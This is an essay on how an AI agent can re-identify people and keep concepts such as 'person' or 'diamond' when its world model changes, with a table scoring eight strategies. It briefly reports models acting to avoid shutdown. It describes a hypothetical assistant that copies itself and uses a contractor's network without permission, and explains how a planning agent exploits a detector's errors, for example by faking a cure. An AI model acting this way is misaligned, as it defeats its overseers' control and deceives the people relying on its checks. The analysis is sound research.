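In *Individuals* (1959), the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that people could not think of a world of objects unless they re-identified some of them. He started from how we pick out something we can't currently perceive. A description may not be enough. *Transcendental response* (2022), a lecture handout on Strawson, gives the example of the composer Gustav Mahler. "The Austrian composer of the Sixth Symphony who died in 1911" seems to fit only one man, but another man in some distant part of the universe might fit it equally well. "The composer of the music now playing" avoids this problem because it refers to something the listener can hear.

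Strawson concluded that we ultimately pick out absent things by their place in a single framework of space and time, centred on what we now perceive. We move around and look away, so we have to keep updating the framework. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* explains, this requires us to recognise objects and places we met earlier. A traveller who never accepted that she was back at the same station would have a separate map for each unbroken stretch of observation, and no way to join the maps. Strawson therefore thought it incoherent to doubt all such recognition while thinking in terms of one framework.

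Barry Stroud objected in 1968 that this doesn't follow. Greenberg, in *Transcendental Arguments*, sets out Strawson's argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. We think of the world as containing things that are the same as things we perceived earlier.
2. We could not think this way without criteria for re-identifying things, which we can meet and often do.
3. Therefore some objects continue to exist while nobody perceives them.

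Stroud objects that a judgement can meet our criteria and still be false. Greenberg compares these criteria to the ones people used to identify witches in the 16th and 17th centuries. To close the gap, Strawson would need the further premise that meeting our best criteria gives us knowledge. Stroud argued that this premise would be enough to answer the sceptic, making the rest of the argument unnecessary. Greenberg thinks Stroud was wrong to claim that every argument of this type needs such a premise, but agrees that there is a gap. The sceptic can always reply that we only have to *believe* that objects persist.

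Even this weaker conclusion matters for an agent under a law, because an agent whose model contains nothing that persists can't represent a debt. But no argument about how the agent has to think can guarantee that it will correctly recognise the person it owes.

An agent's inputs may also lack an obvious spatial arrangement. Strawson considered a creature that could only hear, and asked whether it could think of sounds as things that exist when it isn't hearing them. His best suggestion was a continuous "master sound" whose changing pitch would serve as a kind of position. If the creature heard a tune at one pitch of the master sound, moved away and later returned to that pitch, it could ask whether this was the same tune still playing. So recognising something as the same thing later seems to require something that works like a place, though perhaps not space itself.

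### Two people behind a screen

Suppose a robot owes money to Anna. She and Ben walk behind a screen, and two people come out, one on each side. The robot can't tell from their movements who came out on which side, so it starts with a probability of 0.5 that Anna is on the left.

It can check one feature, such as height, which correctly identifies the person on the left 90% of the time, whoever it is. If the height indicates Anna, the probability that she is on the left becomes

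```
(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9
```

If a second feature, such as voice, is equally reliable, errs independently of the first and also indicates Anna, the probability becomes

```
0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 0.988
```

The two features agree only 82% of the time, though. When they disagree, they cancel out and the probability goes back to 0.5. Overall, the robot's best guess is right 90% of the time whether it uses one feature or both, but the second feature lets it tell when to wait. If it hands over the money only when the features agree, about 1.2% of its payments go to the wrong person instead of 10%.

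As with the pain sensors, this depends on the errors being independent. If height and build are both judged from the same blurred outline and are always wrong together, their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single reading.

Errors accumulate if the robot only follows people from one moment to the next. Suppose that at each step it keeps the label "Anna" on the right person with probability 0.999. At ten steps a second, its chance of making no mistake in 100 seconds (1,000 steps) is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

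In a crowd, a robot that has lost Anna will rarely find her again by luck, so 0.37 is roughly the chance that the label is still right. If only Anna and Ben are present, a second swap undoes the first, and the chance that the label is right is ½ × (1 + 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰), or about 0.57, which is only slightly better than guessing.

Better tracking only delays the problem. Even if a robot tracks correctly with probability 0.9999 at each step, its chance of making no mistake falls to 0.37 after 10,000 steps. Checking new evidence works better. After 100 steps with only Anna and Ben present, the original robot still has a 0.91 chance of being right. If it then checks a feature that is 90% reliable and the result agrees with its label, that chance rises to about 0.99. So a robot that has to repay Anna in ten years mainly needs something to check then, such as her face or a password.

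### The ship of Theseus

In the screen example, Anna is on one side or the other, and more evidence would help the robot find out which. In other cases, an agent can know everything that happened and still not know what its law requires.

According to an ancient story, the Athenians preserved the ship of Theseus by replacing its planks as they rotted. In the 17th century, Thomas Hobbes imagined someone keeping the old planks and putting them back together in their original order. An agent that had promised to return the ship to its owner would then have two ships to choose from. It could have the full history of every plank in its detailed model and still not know which ship to return.

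David Wiggins argued in *Identity and Spatio-Temporal Continuity* (1967) that every true claim of identity must have an answer to the question "same what?" In the ship of Theseus puzzle, the ship whose planks were gradually replaced is plausibly the same ship as the original, because it has been a working ship throughout. The ship reassembled from the old planks is the same collection of planks. Wiggins denied that X could be the same as Y under one concept, such as "collection of planks", and different under another, such as "ship". On his view, the original ship and its collection of planks were always different things, even when they occupied the same place.

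This helps a lawgiver who can say in advance whether the owner should get back a ship or some timber, but it helps less if the lawgiver wrote only "the ship" because nobody expected to have to choose.

### Copies of a person and copies of an agent

Duplication is a harder case. Suppose a machine scans Anna, destroys her body and produces two people exactly like her, each with all her memories. They can't both be Anna, because then they would be the same person, and one can go to Paris while the other stays at home. Nothing about either gives her a better claim to be Anna.

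If Anna has been duplicated, an agent that owed her €100 could pay one of the two Annas, give each €50, or give each €100. Paying one is arbitrary, splitting the money leaves each with half of what she remembers lending, and paying both in full doubles the debt. The choices look worse if Anna was due to serve ten years in prison. The law against killing persons causes no such difficulty, because there are now two persons and it protects both.

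Such cases are common in software. *How to Count AIs*, a 2026 legal paper by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, describes a hypothetical household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection, with help from other companies' models. Three months later, investigators find that the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The assistant and its copies could be counted as one agent or eighteen. Developers can also replace an agent's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its instructions one after another, like the parts of the ship.

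Arbel and colleagues want the law to count agents by their goals. They imagine identical twins, one of whom is always blamed for what the other does. If each twin cares only about herself, punishing the wrong one doesn't deter the other. If both are happy as long as either of them prospers, the one who is free gains from the arrangement, and a court has to punish both to deter them. So the right number of agents is two in the first case and one in the second.

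Counting that way is sensible for deterrence, but it may not suit other laws. Two copies of Anna might share every goal and still each need food, so a law about feeding people should count them separately.

The paper also cites a real case, reported by Business Standard (2019), in which a Brazilian woman had a brief affair with one of two identical twins and couldn't say which. One twin's DNA test was positive, but he blamed his brother, who would have had the same DNA. The judge couldn't identify which man owed the duty, so the court ordered that both be named on the birth certificate and that each pay child support of 30% of the minimum wage, or about $79 a month. This case resembles the screen more than the copying machine, because only one brother was the father.

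Another example is AI company Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of its models, which it made partly because some models had acted to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that this promise can make a system accept shutdown only if what Anthropic preserves shares that system's goals. If the agent is a single conversation with its own memory and task, keeping the weights doesn't preserve it.

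They propose to make recognition unnecessary by having each group of AI systems act through a registered entity, similar to a company, with a human owner and a secret digital key. Every act signed with the key would legally be the entity's own act, however many copies took part. A signature is much easier to recognise again than an agent, but it shows only that the signer had the key. Applying a law that depends on who did something would still require other evidence.

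### Storing a description and searching again

An agent can also lose a concept while every individual stays in view. If it replaces its model, the same people may be in front of the camera although nothing in the new model is labelled "person". De Blanc's translation deals with this by matching the whole old model to the whole new one. Other methods try to preserve one concept at a time. A good test for them is whether an agent keeps its concept of "diamond" when it discovers that atoms, which it had believed indivisible, have parts.

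One method is to store a description outside the model and search the model for a match each time it changes. Hibbard's specifications, such as a person's name with photographs, could work this way. Suppose the description of diamond is "a hard, transparent crystal of atoms that each bond to four others of the same type". This doesn't mention what atoms are made of, so it can still match something in a model that contains protons, neutrons and electrons. If the description also said that the atoms were indivisible, it would match nothing in that model.

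The phrase "of the same type" could cause trouble, though. About 98.9% of natural carbon atoms are carbon-12, and nearly all the rest are carbon-13, which has one more neutron. If the new model treats these as different types, a carbon-12 atom counts only if its four neighbours are also carbon-12. The chance that all five atoms are carbon-12 is 0.989⁵, or about 95%, so about 5% of the atoms in an ordinary diamond would stop counting. The agent might then start purifying diamonds unnecessarily.

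Errors don't build up in a fresh search as they do in tracking, because each search starts from the original description rather than from the result in the previous model. But the agent must also find the terms used in the description. "Hard", "transparent" and "bond" are easier to find than "promise", and a description of a promise would need terms such as "intend" and "rely on", which are about as hard to find as the promise itself. Designers could avoid this by storing pictures or recordings instead of words, but then the search may find the wrong thing because it looks right on camera.

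### Keeping what all the hypotheses share

Designers could instead prepare for a change of model before it happens. In the dialogue *Towards building blocks of ontologies*, Daniel C points out that designers have only current data and theories to work with, but any concept they identify must keep working under later theories. The concept should therefore lie in the information shared by many hypotheses that are likely given the data so far. This differs from a natural latent, which is shared by different parts of the world rather than by different hypotheses about it.

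Each hypothesis then consists of a common core and some extra information that distinguishes it from the others. To find the core, Daniel C suggests searching for the smallest set of components that reproduces the data and still does so with high accuracy when randomly chosen simple components are added. The additions vary from one hypothesis to another, while the core mostly stays the same.

For this to work, a component must keep its meaning when it moves into a new hypothesis. A unit in a neural network doesn't, because we can't tell what an activation of 0.7 means without knowing where the unit is in the network. Daniel C calls a component *relationally complete* if we can work out its meaning from the component alone. Its meaning here is the set of sensory histories that would produce it.

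For example, suppose the input consists of three pixels, each lit (1) or dark (0). The number 2 means nothing by itself, but the pair ("count the lit pixels", 2) picks out the inputs 011, 101 and 110. Another component can build on the count, such as the pair ("is the count even?", yes), which picks out 000, 011, 101 and 110. Its rule refers only to the count, but combined with the count's own rule, it determines the meaning in terms of pixels. Daniel C sketches a proof that components can build on one another in this way without limit, provided that the raw inputs are relationally complete.

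The sketch leaves out the order in which the rules run, so Daniel C gives each component a second rule, which determines what other components it needs first. Daniel C hopes that these components will work in new contexts, as the word "behind" does. Anyone who understands "behind" can understand "A is behind B" even if nobody has seen A or B before. Similarly, a law against harm has to cover people who haven't been born yet.

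If atoms turn out to have parts, this method should preserve "diamond", provided that the designers had already considered this possibility, because "indivisible" would then never have been in the common core. Daniel C makes the same point about chairs. If chairs turn out to consist of quantum fields instead of atoms, a good concept of a chair will support the same predictions as before. But if the data so far contained no sign of isotopes, the core wouldn't settle whether carbon-14 is carbon.

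Alfred Harwood, another participant in the dialogue, objected that learning modern physics seems to change a person's ontology completely. People still use their old intuitions to move a chair because this takes less effort than using relativity, but using a convenient approximation doesn't show that the underlying concept has stayed fixed. Daniel C accepted that both views are reasonable and chose to focus on what the theories share. Like Wentworth and Lorell's answer, this relies on new theories keeping the successful predictions of old ones. The change from one theory to another can also have a short description. For instance, one way to get quantum mechanics is to start from classical mechanics and replace quantities such as momentum with mathematical operators.

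This answers Harwood on predictions, but an ethical law may be about something that the predictions were only evidence for. Suppose a family believes that a ghost makes the noises in its attic, and has a law against disturbing the ghost. A plumber's theory of the pipes predicts the same noises without a ghost. A method that kept only what the two theories share would therefore change the law into one against disturbing the noises.

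Harwood also questioned whether raw inputs have a meaning of their own, since two people can hear the same recording and only the one who knows the language will understand it. Daniel C replied that "meaning" here is the set of environments that could have produced the input, which doesn't depend on the listener, and that interpreting the input correctly is a further task for the people involved. But as with the smile and the grimace, this set can include environments that a law treats differently, and even a perfectly self-contained component may fail to separate them.

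Including more hypotheses also makes the core smaller. If one good hypothesis contains only population densities, "person" won't be common to all the hypotheses. Designers would have to accept concepts that most of the hypotheses share and decide how many hypotheses are enough.

### Pointing to samples

In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that descriptions don't determine what words such as "gold" and "water" refer to. Speakers can fix the reference with samples, so that gold is whatever is the same kind of stuff as the samples. Gold would still be gold if its yellow colour turned out to be an illusion, and iron pyrites isn't gold, however similar it looks.

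Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. He held that XYZ isn't water, and that it wasn't water in 1750 either, when no chemist could have told the two apart. What the word "water" referred to depended on facts about the samples people used it for, including facts that nobody yet knew.

Designers could give an agent a drawer of diamonds and define "diamond" as the kind of stuff in the drawer. When the agent discovered that atoms have parts, its goal wouldn't need a new definition, because the diamonds would still be in the drawer. The agent would have learned more about what makes them diamond.

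But the samples don't determine what counts as the same kind, because each sample belongs to many kinds at once. Everything in the drawer is diamond, but it is also carbon, a crystal and somebody's property. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*. Isotopes raise it again, since "the same kind of atom" could mean atoms with the same number of protons, or atoms with the same number of both protons and neutrons. Chemists classify elements by the number of protons, which largely determines how atoms bond. But things aren't always classified by composition. Jade turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and people went on calling both of them jade.

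Someone therefore has to tell the agent which similarities matter, and that is difficult for the terms in an ethical law. If all the sample persons are human, the agent may decide that only things with human DNA can be persons. Sample promises may have no physical makeup in common, since one was spoken, another written and a third made by a nod.

Some philosophers, including Richard Boyd, have extended this account of reference to moral words such as "good". On his view, "good" refers to whatever properties causally regulate people's use of it. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected with a moral version of Putnam's planet, where different properties regulate the use of "good". If Boyd were right, we and the people there would be talking about different things when we used the word, just as "water" refers to water here and to XYZ on Putnam's planet. But it seems more natural to say that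 we disagree about what is good. If Horgan and Timmons are right, an agent couldn't settle what a moral term covers just by finding what its samples have in common.

### Noticing when features come apart

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong introduced the term *model splintering* in 2020 for what happens when concepts that work in one model stop working in another. In the old model, several features may always occur together, so it makes no difference which of them defines the concept. In the new model, some can occur without the others. Armstrong's formal version concerns reward functions, which score outcomes. A reward function splinters if there are several natural ways to extend it to the new model and they give different scores to situations that could actually occur.

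The concept "carbon" needn't splinter as soon as the agent discovers that atoms have parts. While the agent knows only about carbon-12, "six protons", "a mass of 12" and "able to bond to four others" all pick out the same atoms. The concept splinters when the agent learns about carbon-14, which has six protons and bonds in the same way but has a mass of 14. An agent that watches for splintering would notice that its old definitions no longer pick out the same atoms, and could ask someone what to do before it turned any carbon-14 into diamond.

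If nobody is available to ask, the cautious choice depends on the law. An agent whose goal is to make diamond can count only what is diamond under every surviving definition. An agent that must not kill persons should protect anything that is a person under at least one of them. Laws that divide something among people have no cautious choice. If an agent must share a fixed supply of medicine equally among all persons, treating a doubtful case as a person leaves less for everybody else.

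This method can be combined with any of the other three because, unlike them, it doesn't specify what the concept covers in the new model. For example, an agent could search the new model for its stored description of the concept, compare the result with its samples, and stop if they disagree.

The agent could also stop too often. Thirty yes-or-no features have over a billion combinations, so almost any new person may have one that the agent has never seen. Someone has to decide which features matter enough to raise an alarm. The method also misses differences that the agent doesn't represent. If its model had only one variable for looking happy and being happy, the agent wouldn't notice when someone looked happy but wasn't.

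### Keeping the original recordings

A long-standing promise can require both kinds of recognition. Suppose an agent promised Anna €100 and recorded this as "variable 4,117 is owed 100". If it later replaces its model with one that has no variable 4,117, the record no longer identifies Anna or the debt.

If the agent also kept the video of their conversation, it could run the video through the new model and look for Anna and the promise again. The format of the agent's inputs depends on its sensors, not its theories, so the recording remains usable as long as the new model can process it. The agent would still need a way to find "promise" in the new model and to check that the woman who comes to collect the money is the woman in the video.

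## How to judge a strategy for locating concepts

An agent that has changed its model could train a separate program to find the concept "promise" in the new model. The old model would generate thousands of imagined scenes, some with promises and some without. The new model would process the same scenes, and the program would learn which of the new model's internal states occur when the old model detects a promise.

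Success is hard to define. The program could score well by copying the old model's judgements, including its mistakes, and the old model can only generate scenes it can already represent. If the program and the old model disagree about a scene, nobody can tell which is right without knowing the correct answer. Anyone who knew the correct answer in every case would already have a grounding map and wouldn't need the program. Designers therefore have to judge a strategy by other signs, and a good match between model and concept is a weaker sign than it seems.

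### A rock that implements every machine

A *finite automaton* is an abstract machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for which state follows which. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the proof using a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 as the physical system and a machine that alternates between states A and B as the automaton.

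Gravity and radiation from outside keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If s₁ is the set of states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇, we can define a as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and b as "s₂, s₄ or s₆". The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the machine goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. We could match any other sequence of seven steps by grouping the seven sets differently.

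Shagrir, in *Computation Implementation Cognition*, cites John Searle's similar claim that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) adds that someone who knew the mapping could in principle connect a monitor to the rock and display the program's output. The same method gives a grounding map from a rock to "Anna is unhurt and Ben has kept his promise". An agent free to choose its map could always find one under which it had obeyed the law.

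In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman made a related objection to Bertrand Russell's view that science tells us only about the structure of the unobservable world. Bueno and Meier (2019) explain in *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection* that a collection of things can have virtually any structure, provided there are enough of them. For example, nine pebbles have the structure of noughts and crosses if we number them from 1 to 9 and call three pebbles "in line" when their numbers sum to 15. But all we have learned about the pebbles is that there are nine.

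Lutz (2017), in *Newman’s Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman’s Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. If we know only that *some* relations with a certain structure exist, we know little more than how many things there are, but if we know the structure of the relations that actually hold between the things, we know a great deal, even if we can't say what those relations are. Similarly, there is trivially some way of reading persons into a model, but we would learn something if we found that the parts the model uses for prediction are related to one another as persons are.

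### Neural networks that match every algorithm

Researchers often test whether a neural network follows a particular algorithm. They choose an intermediate step of the algorithm, such as checking whether two inputs are equal, and a map that locates the result of that step in the network. They run the network on one input, save the part that the map picks out, and insert it while the network processes another input. If the network follows the algorithm, the output should change as the algorithm predicts. The map's score is the share of swaps that have the predicted effect.

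Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, that every output can be reached from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

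They then tested how easily such maps can be learned. In one task, a small network received two pairs of lists, with four numbers in each list, and had to decide whether the lists matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect a layer's activity, the scores dropped sharply in the third layer. With flexible non-linear maps, they were almost perfect in every layer. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights.

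The other task used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate step, which checks whether the names appear in the same order the second time. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every tested size while the models' weights were still random. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start of training.

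A designer who trained a flexible map to find "harm" in an agent's model could get an excellent score even if the model didn't represent harm, because the map itself would be computing it.

### Counterfactuals and restricted maps

Chalmers replies to Putnam that the rock matches only one run of the machine. To implement a machine, a system must also be one that would have behaved correctly in circumstances that never arose. If a cloud had passed over the rock at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that the map doesn't cover. The map also has no counterpart for any state that the machine didn't enter during those seven minutes.

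But Chalmers shows that this requirement is easy to meet. Suppose a system contains a clock, which steps through its states whatever happens, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting can stand for a different run of an automaton, so the system implements every automaton that takes no inputs. For automata with inputs, a record of all the inputs so far can replace the clock. For example, suppose one machine always outputs 0, and another tests whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine has a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements the second.

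Chalmers therefore turns to machines whose states have separate parts, and requires each part to correspond to its own region of the physical system. Very few systems implement a given complex machine of this kind. But the requirement is too strict for neural networks, because they can spread one concept over many units that also represent other concepts. Sutter and colleagues' maps keep the parts separate, but only after transforming a whole layer, and that transformation makes the match trivial again.

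*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's: over a limited time, every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a program. Bishop and Chalmers disagree about what this implies for minds. An agent under a law can set that dispute aside, because it has to compare plans it won't carry out and so needs a map that is also right about what would happen if it did.

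Another reply is to allow only certain maps, such as linear ones. The triviality result no longer applies to linear maps, and on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model their scores rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. But Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, so a designer who allowed only linear maps might miss the concept that a law needs. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task, which suggests that the maps had partly learned the task themselves.

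Philosophers have also restricted the maps in response to Newman. Bueno and Meier revive Rudolf Carnap's idea that only real physical relations that people can experience should count. Being "in line" on the beach would not count, because it depends only on the numbers somebody gave the pebbles. Bueno and Meier also want a theory to state what it is about, such as particles, genes or markets. For an agent's model, the corresponding restriction on relations is to count only those the model uses to make predictions.

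*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that even a contrived map gives someone control over a network in principle, but argues that it explains little. A good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. If a child uses a general rule for "same" to judge whether two faces have the same expression, the child should also be able to judge whether two arrows point the same way. Sutter and colleagues' maps scored low on a test of this kind, in which the names in the test sentences were different from those in training.

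### Charging for the map's length

A map might sort 1,000 states of a detailed model into four classes, such as "unhurt", "hurt", "dead" and "nobody there". Writing the map as a table takes 2 bits per state, or 2,000 bits in total. A table can produce any sorting, including one that makes a rock obey the simpler model's law, so a map counts as a discovery about the detailed model only if its description is much shorter than 2,000 bits.

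Designers will usually know the right class for only some of the states. If they have labelled 150, the labels contain 300 bits. Fewer than 2²⁰⁰ maps have descriptions shorter than 200 bits. If the labels were random, each of these maps would fit all 150 with probability 4⁻¹⁵⁰, or 2⁻³⁰⁰, so the chance that any of them would fit is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A map this short that fits every label therefore almost certainly reflects a real pattern. A 2,000-bit table that fits them is no evidence of a pattern, because 4⁸⁵⁰ different tables fit the same labels and differ in how they classify the other 850 states.

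For a rock, the map gets longer the more the rock is supposed to have done. A chess game of 80 moves, with about 32 choices at each, takes about 400 bits to write down. A map that reads 1,000 such games into a rock therefore takes about 400,000 bits, which is as long as a list of the games, so the rock adds nothing. For a chess computer, the map describes how the computer stores its board, which might take 5,000 bits however many games it plays.

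Penalizing maps with long descriptions doesn't exclude everything that Putnam's argument allows. A clock implements a machine that alternates between A and B under the very short map "odd minutes are A", but this is harmless because the machine does nothing else. The penalty also depends on the language used to describe the map. A designer could avoid it by choosing a language with a one-word name for a contrived map, so the designer should fix the language before looking at the model.

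Accuracy and length can conflict. Suppose a 300-bit rule gets 20 of the 1,000 states wrong. Listing these exceptions with their correct classes takes about 170 bits, for a total of about 470. By this measure, the shorter rule is better than a 700-bit one that gets every state right. But the list corrects only the states on it, so the shorter rule may still get one in fifty new states wrong, and those may be the cases that matter most to the law. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers studying simpler tests of what networks represent argued over this trade-off and never settled it.

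### What else a strategy has to get right

A map must agree with the cases that people can label with confidence. Reading "corner" as "odd number" in the number game fails this test, because the corners hold 2, 4, 6 and 8. But the test alone rules out too few maps, as the 4⁸⁵⁰ tables show.

The map must also give correct predictions when someone intervenes. If a map labels a patient as in pain whenever an alarm rings, it may match every record from a hospital ward where nobody touches the alarms. But an agent that used this map would conclude that switching off the alarm relieves pain. A map can fail in this way even when no one tampers with anything. In the four-state example, a 30% risk of harm became 50% for a robot that chose the state.

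A strategy should either give a unique answer or report that it can't. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps matched the same trained network to two different algorithms. One compares each pair of lists separately and then combines the results, while the other compares only the left-hand pair and then works out the answer in a single step. So we can't tell from these maps whether the network compares the right-hand pair separately. Similarly, the structure of the ring of four places doesn't show which place is north. An agent that finds several equally good matches should ask someone instead of averaging over them. If it split Anna's €100 between her and a lookalike, for example, Anna would get less than she should.

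A strategy should locate the same concept even when the agent's model changes. Designers can test this by shuffling the units of a network and rearranging its weights so that every output stays the same. A strategy that had located pain at "unit 137" would then point to something else.

A stable strategy should keep every verdict the same when only the format changes, and when the agent learns a new fact, it should change only the verdicts that fact is relevant to. Pärnpuu describes an agent that reads only letters and then learns about punctuation. "You know what this is" may now turn out to be a question, and an agent with a duty to answer questions should respond differently. Another agent drives people to work because this helps the economy. If it learns astrophysics and starts measuring its effect on the whole universe, each trip will seem worthless, and it may stop driving. This agent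 should keep judging its trips in the old context.

Finally, the agent must be able to compute the answer. The theorem about unrestricted maps also covers an algorithm that copies the first list of numbers before working out the answer, but the trained maps scored only about 50% on it. The information seemed to be present in the network, but the maps were too small to extract it. De Blanc's translation between models has a similar problem of scale. It needs two tables of 10¹² numbers each for two models with a million states each, and a picture of just 100 black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible states.

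### Reliability under search

A detector that is right 99.99% of the time can still be too unreliable for an agent that plans, because the agent searches through many plans and keeps those the detector approves, rather than meeting cases at random. If the detector wrongly approves one bad plan in 10,000, and the agent considers 100,000 plans that are nearly all bad, about ten bad plans will pass. The chance that none will pass is about 1 in 22,000.

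How much the detector's mistaken approvals matter depends on how many good plans there are. If it approves ten bad plans along with 90 that would cure a patient, one in ten approved plans is bad. If only one plan would work, ten of the eleven approved plans are bad. Difficult tasks are therefore the most dangerous, because they have few real solutions but just as many false ones. The agent may also prefer the easiest approved plan, and faking a cure is often easier than curing someone.

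To keep the chance of any false approval among 100,000 plans at 1%, the detector's error rate would have to be about 1 in 10 million. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector is that good takes about 30 million test cases without a single error. If a second detector's errors were independent of the first one's, both would approve the same bad plan only once in 100 million cases. But two detectors trained on the same scenes will probably fail on the same tricks.

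Even these figures assume that the bad plans resemble the test cases. An agent that uses the detector's score to guide its search will move towards plans that score well, including those that score well by mistake, so it may find the detector's errors much faster than random sampling would.

One could require that a detector never approve a bad plan, even if it rejects some good ones. The detector must also approve some good plans that people couldn't have judged for themselves, because otherwise a detector that rejects everything would pass. Keeping errors small on average, as the approximate versions of natural latents do, isn't enough to meet this standard.

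### Concepts that refer to nothing

A law may be about something that doesn't exist. Pärnpuu's example is a system ordered to find the sister of a man who has no sister. If the system searches for the woman who best fits a description, it will always find somebody. If one woman in a million fits the description by chance, about 4,000 of the world's roughly 4 billion women and girls will fit it. To be able to report "no such person", a strategy has to compare the best match with what chance alone would produce, or use a relation such as "has the same parents", which none of the 4,000 is likely to meet.

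De Blanc's translation can't indicate that a new state has no counterpart among the old ones. For each new state, the translation's probabilities over the old states must add up to 1, so the new state is treated as a mixture of old ones even when none corresponds to it.

Pärnpuu also imagines a medieval engineer who builds a machine to eradicate disease and gives it a model in which witches cause disease. The machine would kill supposed witches and eventually notice that people were still falling ill. What it did next would depend on how it located the concept "witch". If it searched for a description such as "woman who harms others by magic", it would find nobody. If it defined witches as whatever causes disease, it would target bacteria and viruses. That would serve the engineer's purpose, but it is hardly what "witch" meant. If it learned the concept from samples of women whom courts had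 convicted of witchcraft, it would go on killing innocent people.

How the agent should respond to a report of "no referent" depends on the law. A man who has no sister can't break a law against lying to his sister, so the agent can ignore that law. But if the agent is ordered to find his sister, it should tell whoever gave the order that it can't be carried out. If the agent may not have looked everywhere, "not found yet" is a more accurate report than "no referent".

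### Whether a strategy can be neutral about values

Borderline cases such as carbon-14 and chimpanzees make it difficult to treat locating concepts as a purely technical task and leave all moral questions to the people who write the law. Choosing a map that returns "yes" or "no" for every case means choosing an answer for these cases too.

Some researchers have argued on an AI safety forum that this leads to a puzzle. They imagine an automatic method that starts from a set of easy cases, which people can label perfectly, and produces a reporter that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?". The reporter never answers "yes" wrongly, and it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. The argument then runs:

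1. Since the new "yes" answers are certain to be right, people can add those cases to the easy set.
2. They can run the method again on the larger set and get further answers.
3. If they can always find a predictor whose internal calculations support another step, the process can stop only when it answers every case correctly.
4. Some of those cases are so unfamiliar that a correct answer depends on what people want the concept for.
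5. But the original labels contained no information about what people want, so where did it come from?

The researchers illustrate the fourth step with a surgical robot that turns a pet dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. The dog seems healthy, but it can't digest any food on Earth and will starve. Turning a diamond into its mirror image does no harm, and neither does moving or rotating the dog. To recognize that mirroring the dog matters, a system seems to need to know what people value in dogs.

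They did not prove that such a method is impossible, or even that the repeated process would reach its end point. The guarantee would also have to be absolute, because even rare errors would enter the labels and build up over the rounds, as they did for the robot that tracked Anna.

Commenters objected that the argument starts with only cases that have a definite answer, then shifts to the cases the puzzle depends on, in which the question itself has become unclear. One commenter added that assuming every case has a correct answer already assumes that somebody has settled how to extend the concept. The reporter could instead answer "ambiguous", and a planner could keep to plans under which the diamond is clearly safe. The researchers replied that knowing when to answer "ambiguous" also requires knowledge of people's values.

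The reply is partly right. An agent can notice that the mirror-image dog is unusual, and predict that it will starve, without knowing anyone's values. It could flag every case in which features that used to occur together no longer do. But almost every new case is unusual in some way, and an agent that flags them all is useless. To ignore a new haircut and flag a mirror-image body, it needs to know which differences matter to people, and that depends on what they value.

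A strategy can be fairly neutral when it translates clear cases from one model to another, but not when it decides where the unclear cases begin. It should report the unclear cases and let the lawgiver decide them. Even the labels on clear cases reflect the values of whoever assigned them. Pärnpuu notes that a few hundred years ago "person" didn't include slaves in several parts of the world. A machine built then could have matched its makers' labels perfectly and kept the concept unchanged ever since. The criteria measure how faithfully an agent applies a law's terms, so an agent can meet them while applying an unjust law.

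### Scoring the strategies

The table scores eight strategies on the eight criteria. "Partly" means the strategy meets the criterion only under extra conditions, and a question mark means nobody has shown whether it does. The scores are rough judgements based on the examples and results for each strategy.

| Strategy | Data | Intervention | Short map | Unique or flagged | Stable | Search | No referent | Computable |
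|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only hypotheses in the law's terms | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No | Partly |
| Translate the new model into the old one | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | ? | No | No |
| Search for a stored description | Partly | ? | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | ? |
| Use natural latents or condensation | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
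| Train a reporter on labelled scenes | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Find the latest common cause of the readings | Yes | Partly | ? | Yes | Partly | Partly | ? | No |
| Point to samples | Yes | ? | Yes | No | Yes | ? | No | ? |
| Keep the core that good hypotheses share | Yes | ? | Yes | No | Partly | ? | No | ? |

Natural latents get a "No" for intervention because their guarantee covers only the observations that both agents expect, and an agent can cause different ones. They get a "No" for short maps because the theorems show that a translation exists but do not limit its length. The trained reporter does badly because a reporter that simulates human beliefs gets the same training score as one that reads the predictor's own variables.

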